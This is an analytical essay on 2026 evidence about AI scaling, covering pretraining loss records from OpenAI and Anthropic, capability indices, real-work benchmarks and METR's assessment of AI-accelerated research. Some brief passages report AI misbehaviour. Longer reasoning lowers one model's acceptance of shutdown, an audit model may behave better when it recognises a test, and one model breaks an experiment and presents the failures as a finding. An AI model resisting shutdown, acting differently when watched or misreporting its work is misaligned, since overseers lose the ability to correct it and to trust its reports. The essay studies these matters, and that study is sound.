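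In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, but when Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding a few examples of real students to the prompt largely fixed this. Longer reasoning also changed some answers to safety questions. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent, while o3's share rose from 72 to 76 percent.

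Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. A follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), tested models on other benchmarks. Longer answers were less accurate on some and more accurate on others. When the researchers added distracting text, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. That study also sorted answers by length, so confusion may again be part of the explanation.

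*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews evidence that accuracy first rises with reasoning length and then falls as models start to repeat themselves. In some cases a model reaches the right answer, rechecks it, and ends with a wrong one. A straight line fitted to results from short and medium reasoning times would not predict that decline.

### Problems with checkable answers

Most of these studies measure success at tasks directly, so they don't need to predict benchmark scores from loss, which is uncertain. But they mostly use problems whose answers a program can check, such as contest mathematics, code with tests, and games. Automatic checking also makes these problems suitable for reinforcement learning, so progress on them may be faster than on other work.

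Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this concern. On three of its four measures of AI progress, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. On the fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

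Longer tasks can still have checkable results. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked AI agents on 134 tasks that a computer can run, for about 38,000 hours in total. Average performance followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time spent on the task, and early progress could be used to forecast later progress. Working for a day with feedback is closer to a real job than answering an exam question, but many jobs don't provide such clear feedback.

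One comparison in OpenAI's o1 announcement didn't depend on known answers. People compared responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1, with responses from GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

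## The loss records OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, so its results depend partly on how good that model is. After GPT-4, outsiders could seldom measure the quality of the leading companies' base models, because the companies rarely shared their pretraining losses. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's base models. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's losses, going back to the first Claude model.

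Both records show loss falling over time, but they do not show how much of the fall came from scale, so they cannot test link 1 (more scale gives lower loss). They are more useful for link 2 (lower loss gives better benchmark scores), because Kaplan compared the losses with a capability index.

### Thirteen losses on private code

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only make use of an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of text. On that view, one follows progress in AI by tracking how well models predict. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Pachocki also likes the loss because it is a single number, doesn't reach a maximum as easily as benchmark scores, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

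OpenAI measured every model on the same code from its internal codebase, a test its staff have long trusted. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes them calling the codebase the best held-out text they have and joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for a company's code.) They worry that if the test resembles the training text, a change that only helps a model memorise will look like a gain in intelligence.

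The table gives six of the values. The first two are approximate and come from overfeed.news, and the other four come from 机器之心. The last column is the exponential of minus the loss, which is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
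| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The increase from 40 to 47 percent, over more than three and a half years of work, compounds from token to token. For a typical stretch of 20 tokens, the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra gives the whole sequence about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 did.

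These values don't match OpenAI's 2023 chart, where GPT-4's loss on internal code was about 1.2 bits per word, or 0.83 nats. OpenAI describes the new test as its current main evaluation dataset, so the company has probably changed the code, the unit or both. People outside OpenAI therefore can't place the new points on the curve it used to forecast GPT-4's loss.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses by date, with a break in February 2026. Before the break the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and after it by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, which seems right because the chart plots released models by release date and would plot this one at a point months earlier in its development.

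The ratio of 7.1 is imprecise because the earlier rate is so close to zero that a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. With the later rate held at 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.016 would make the ratio about 10, and a rate of 0.039 would make it 4. METR now gives a range of about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

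Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, questioned the measurements, partly because the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set can't support conclusions about tiny differences, such as the 0.006 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But it is a poor explanation for the drop of roughly 0.14 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because every model was tested on the same code, and an unusually easy sample would have been easy for all of them.

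Ord also objected that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. This would help them predict OpenAI's codebase even if they predicted English no better, so the chart could overstate general progress. Open-weight models provide some evidence against this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the three correlated strongly. OpenAI could settle the question for its own models by publishing their losses on prose.

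A change of tokenizer may have distorted the earlier part of the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI roughly doubled it for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one, a loss of 0.91 per token would rise to 0.96 even if the model predicted the file equally well.

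Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for this. If it didn't, GPT-4o may have been a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than the chart shows, and METR's ratio is too high. But the change was made in 2024, so it can't have caused the break in 2026.

### A backlog at OpenAI

There is also a fairly mundane explanation for the break. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

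gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and used computing power it already had for a few progressively larger runs. Outside estimates put the length of a very large run at three to four months, and gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six, so the timing fits. On this account, the steep line shows a backlog clearing, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

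Anthropic's losses provide a partial check. These are some of the values that 机器之心 took from its chart:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
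| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 doesn't show that it predicts code better than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, because each company tests on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, says that only the slopes are comparable. Even the slopes may not be, because the same improvement in a model would produce a smaller drop in loss if Anthropic's test code is more predictable or its tokens are shorter. It is safer to compare each company's recent rate with its own earlier rate.

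From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.013, or roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year, a modest acceleration at most. Ending the line at the unreleased model instead gives about twice the earlier rate, but that mixes released and unreleased models. The loss of Anthropic's unreleased models fell quickly, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three months is a short time to establish a trend.

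According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's had kept falling. This fits gw's explanation, since a company that hadn't stalled would have had less to catch up on. There may still have been a real acceleration across the industry, but probably one much smaller than a factor of seven.

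### Loss by date is not a scaling law

As Raschka argues, OpenAI's chart is evidence that pretraining is not plateauing. But its horizontal axis shows the date instead of compute, and OpenAI may have changed the compute, data, design and training method all at once between models.

You can't calculate the missing compute from the loss. Suppose a company changed only compute, and the reducible loss falls as compute to the power of −0.1, an invented exponent. The table shows how much more compute the company would need to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76, given different values for the test code's irreducible loss, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

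| Irreducible loss | Extra compute needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 14 times |
| 0.5 | 74 times |
| 0.6 | 540 times |

Better algorithms or data could also have produced the whole drop with no extra compute, and the chart would look the same.

Steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration either. If compute quadrupled each year, with the same exponent and an irreducible loss of 0.5, a loss that started at 0.90 would fall by 0.052 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and 0.039 in the third. So if the break is real, OpenAI must have increased its compute faster than before or improved its recipe, and it may well have done both.

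Anthropic has said a little more about compute. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used much less, according to 机器之心. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than three times as much compute. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for safety obligations, and a frontier model can apparently fall below it.

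Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in models' abilities. He considers a model's pretraining loss much more informative about the model than the total compute of its training run. He thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

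This is consistent with the scaling laws, because a better algorithm moves the whole curve down and a developer can still lower the loss further by using more compute. But it weakens forecasts of progress that combine projected compute with a fixed curve. If Kaplan is right, such a forecast would have missed most of the recent gains. An upper limit that applies to most of the models is not enough to check the claim. That would require the compute and loss of each model, and ideally some runs that used an old recipe at a new scale.

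### The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki says that an OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that readers should expect further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki also suggests that advances in pretraining could come much faster as soon as 2027.

The first claim describes what had already happened. gw infers from labels on OpenAI's chart that the mathematical breakthrough came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an unreleased model with the same pretraining. The loss and the ability did occur together, but a finished model's ability also depends on its reinforcement learning and how long it gets to reason. To show that a loss of 0.76 mattered, OpenAI would have to give a base model with a loss of 0.80 or 0.85 the same post-training and reasoning time and find that it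 failed on the same problems.

The second claim is a prediction about the loss window from 0.68 to 0.70, where the average probability given to the right token reaches 50 percent and the perplexity falls to 2. There is no known reason why anything should happen at that point. The claim seems to rest on the fact that notable abilities have kept appearing as the loss fell.

OpenAI may reach the window soon. Its unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At METR's rate of 0.156 a year, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, between February and late March 2027. This only extrapolates a trend by date from less than a year of data, and gw's explanation implies that the trend will slow down.

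But reaching the window won't test much, because Pachocki doesn't specify which capabilities should appear there. OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval results was specific enough to be proven wrong on the easiest problems. A comparable forecast for a loss of 0.70 would need to specify tasks that models at 0.73 can't do, the next model's post-training and reasoning time, and the expected success rate. Without those details, a disappointing result at 0.69 could always be attributed to weak post-training.

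Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with perceived real-world performance. The correlation over the whole period is hard to deny, since GPT-6.2 Astra is far better than GPT-3.5 on both measures. But almost anything that improved steadily between 2022 and 2026 would correlate with performance. A better test is to compare the performance of models with equal losses.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

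Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table gives figures from 机器之心. The OpenAI and Anthropic losses come from different code, so the second column can only be compared between rows from the same company.

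| Model | Loss on the company's own code | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
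| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Ivanov notes Epoch AI's estimate that the best models gain 16.6 ECI points a year. If the points on the two indexes are about the same size, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is well over a year of progress with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss but gain about 10 points between them.

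Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration, which probably favours Claude. You therefore can't conclude from the table that Fable 5.2 is better than GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem, since both are OpenAI models in public configurations.

Small gaps in the index mean little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 an ECI of 152, with a range of 149 to 157. The unreleased Claude from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be noise. Otherwise, lower losses go with higher scores among the 2026 Claude models in the table, as Pachocki would expect. The models with lower losses also came out later, so they had any improvements Anthropic had made to its post-training in the meantime.

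The table rules out a fixed relationship between pretraining loss and the scores that companies advertise. It does not refute the earlier finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have about the same abilities, because that finding concerned base models and Kaplan's index scores come from finished ones.

### Two accelerations at different times

The two measures also changed pace at different times. ECI's growth rate nearly doubled from about April 2024, which Epoch AI notes roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in that period. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but neither ECI nor METR's own index accelerated.

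In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the frontier down by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speedup that year but a similar one, also about twofold, in late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, and not from coding agents speeding up its research. This is plausible, although the data for a single company are sparse and noisy.

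On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ both in how well they predict and in how effectively they use extra output tokens, such as written-out reasoning. Benchmarks in both indexes let models write at length, so getting better at either can raise a model's score. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and more in prediction since then. In that case, the indexes could rise smoothly even though the loss stayed flat for years and then suddenly dropped.

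METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its usual reports. Two observations from OpenAI fit it. According to overfeed.news, letting a model reason in writing doesn't reduce its perplexity, so the loss seems to measure something that extra reasoning doesn't improve. 机器之心 reports that as the loss fell, OpenAI's models could do more tasks without any written reasoning. If the hypothesis holds up, a good test of link 2 would compare the loss with scores on questions that models must answer immediately.

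### Open-weight models at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that scores can rise while the loss stays the same, but they don't show how much of the overall trend this accounts for. Ivanov estimated this using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data had been collected, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers.

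Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI from the loss of its base model and the release date of the finished model. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation. If two models came out a year apart but their base models have the same loss, the formula predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher, with a 95 percent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so the gain at a fixed loss was 52 percent of the total trend, with a range of 35 to 75 percent.

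This is the most useful evidence about loss and ability from late 2026, because Ivanov could run every model himself on the same text. The estimate changed little whether he used code, web text or other material. Limiting the analysis to one company's models sometimes changed it more, but always within the margin of error.

However, the 52 percent isn't a measurement of post-training, because the date in the formula stands for every improvement over those 18 months that doesn't show up in the loss, including longer reasoning and better pretraining data for the skills that ECI tests. He also used only nineteen models and had to leave out one of the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on his machine.

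Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Judging by Kaplan's figures, their gain at a fixed loss has at times been larger. The three Claude Sonnet models gained about 10 points in eight months, or roughly 16 a year. This may be partly because Ivanov included only reasoning models, which leaves out the jump that came when companies first trained their models to reason.

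### Loss as a limit

Pachocki published the losses partly to propose that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If Ivanov's estimate carried over, a cap on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies would move effort from pretraining to post-training.

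Such a cap would also change what a reported loss means. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside and without weakening the finished model. According to 机器之心, it could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or train with an objective other than next-token prediction. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the company would give up nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

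Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. Companies have a reason to measure the loss honestly as long as they use it only for their own research, and the 2026 records are most trustworthy for that use.

Kaplan also objects that a cap would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of misaligned behaviour. Kaplan compared four Claude models that entered post-training at the same time. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus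 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the larger and stronger base models did better. He treats this as preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, and a model may behave better when it recognises an audit.

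## Company evidence on real work and transformative effects

OpenAI and Anthropic have released data relating loss to benchmark scores, but not to real work or transformative effects. The fullest company study of link 3 in the chain (better scores mean ability at real work) is OpenAI's GDPval, which compares models with experienced professionals. The best evidence for link 4 (this ability transforms research or the economy) comes from inside Anthropic, where staff use Claude to develop the next Claude. None of this work on links 3 and 4 shows how the results change with a model's size or pretraining loss.

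### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals to turn their own work into tasks for AI models. The OpenAI team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. In each, it chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total wages. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The professionals who wrote the 1,320 tasks had an average of 14 years of experience. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours, and a few take weeks.

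For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's deliverable with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6 percent of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 percent. In later launch posts, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

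The grading was only partly blind because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71 percent of the time. But random disagreement pulls scores towards the middle, so it is more likely to hide a gap between models and professionals than to create one.

GDPval is close to the right test for link 3, but it provides little evidence about scale. The scores of OpenAI's models rose roughly in a straight line with release date, and o3 and GPT-5 did better at higher reasoning effort. Neither result relates scores to parameters, pretraining compute or loss. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 points without any change to the model, and eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. To connect GDPval to scaling laws, OpenAI would have to give the tasks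 to a family of models that differ only in size, as DeepMind did when it tested the Gopher family on exams.

The tasks are also better defined than most jobs. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the model cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work, proprietary software and tasks that depend on talking to people, and they found that models did worse when given less context. These limits matter because one version of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires AI to do most full-time jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most actual jobs.

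Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval should not choose occupations by their share of GDP, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and AI research, and leaves out government and real estate. They have a rival product to promote, but the better benchmark does depend on which route to transformative AI you have in mind. GDPval is more useful for judging whether AI could do most work, and GDPx is more useful for judging whether it could speed up research.

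### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own tasks

The Remote Labor Index, which outside researchers introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index launched. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3 percent for that model and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

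That is a very large gain in a year. An index score is also a poor predictor of success at paid work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 score almost the same on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, yet Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects. All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of this difference, since a client either accepts a project or doesn't.

Epoch AI ran the same kind of test on its own work. In the first round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff checked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

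Hong and colleagues count 65 percent as failing the task because they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results from an employee. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

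Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index. So models with similar scores on the index can differ a lot at real work.

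Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and a model can fail to match Epoch AI's house style while doing work another employer would accept. The averages may also understate what AI can do at Epoch AI, because removing solved tasks keeps a benchmark useful but leaves the clearest successes out of the score. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

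Hong and colleagues suggest that this explains why AI's economic effects have trailed its benchmark scores. Someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that is 65 percent right, which can use up much of the time saved. They expect the effects to grow as models reach the full standard on more tasks. That is a reasonable account of how link 3 might lead to link 4, but eleven tasks aren't enough to test it.

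### The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads

AI research is the only field where companies have measured AI's effect on a whole organisation's work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed several measures, including how much AI research is done by AI. The paper estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

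IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the result on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

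Claude was judging Claude's contribution, which is an obvious weakness. The jump from under 1 to 26 percent may also look more sudden than the underlying change, for the same reason that exact-match scores jump. If many kinds of work were just below the "AI-led" level in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of them above it.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 percent is a share of researchers' time, Claude's part now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to check what it produces.

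Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

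### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published that November. Its main finding is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

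The public part of the evidence is the growth of AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of these figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to before October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
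| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could describe a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models make that description harder to believe. However, their scores come from Anthropic, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

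The estimate for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR does not choose between these explanations.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that help from AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The 80 percent figure matters most for link 4 and is the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

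The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research doesn't come from a scaling law. Training compute kept growing, which presumably explains part of the earlier rate of progress but not the increase in that rate. This agrees with Kaplan's claim that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in Claude's abilities.

It would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic's researchers work only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the number must be higher. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps, and the numbers in the first are invented:

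1. Suppose that training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. They have to improve three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, algorithmic progress grows as the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
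3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement between the two figures is less reassuring because METR had criticised Anthropic's staff survey six months earlier. The second step also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weight. If labour counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, tripling algorithmic progress would take about five times as much labour instead of nine.

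In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the assessment as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. The assessment doesn't test the milder view that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson also raises the possibility that some algorithms only work, or can only be discovered, at larger scales. In that case, research would still depend on ever-larger training runs, even though scale did not cause the recent acceleration.

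METR measured progress with a benchmark index, so the finding is that AI helps Anthropic raise its benchmark scores faster. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how far it applies to broader abilities. AI research is also unusually well suited to AI because its experiments run on computers and produce numerical results. A similar speed-up in medicine or materials science would have to overcome delays from laboratory work and clinical trials.

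Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly a doubling that AI plausibly caused. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to a system that designs its own successor without human help. METR's staff found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

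### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

Some company documents argue directly from the growth of AI's inputs to transformative AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan depends on four assumptions:

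| Assumption | Grounds given |
| --- | --- |
| AI will not necessarily stop at human level | No fundamental blocker is visible in current methods. AlphaFold already understands proteins far better than any person, and merely running human-level skills at greater speed and scale could exceed what people achieve. |
| Powerful AI could arrive by 2030 | The authors find this plausible but are highly uncertain. |
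| Progress could feed on itself | In some models of economic growth, automated research produces more and better AI systems, which then do more research. |
| General ability will not jump while inputs grow gradually | AI progress so far does not appear to contain such jumps. |

These reasons justify preparing, which requires less evidence than making a forecast. A safety plan that ignored a plausible danger would be bad even if the danger never arrived. People who cite the paper as evidence that AGI will come by 2030 are therefore claiming more than Shah and colleagues do.

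The first three assumptions look stronger at the end of 2026 than they did in April 2025. The mathematical results that OpenAI linked to a loss of about 0.76 are evidence against a ceiling at human level, at least in mathematics. METR's assessment suggests that the feedback loop has begun, since AI already seems to speed up AI research, but it does not show that the loop will keep accelerating.

Scaling bears most directly on the last assumption, because compute is one of the inputs Shah and colleagues have in mind. The evidence is mixed. Individual abilities have often appeared suddenly as models grew, while averages over many tasks have moved more smoothly. The assumption concerns only general ability, and it allows very fast progress in calendar time as long as the inputs grow just as fast. This makes the assumption hard to refute, because if research effort by AI counts as an input, almost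 any sudden gain can be attributed to a sudden increase in effort.

### The scaling argument in *Core Views*

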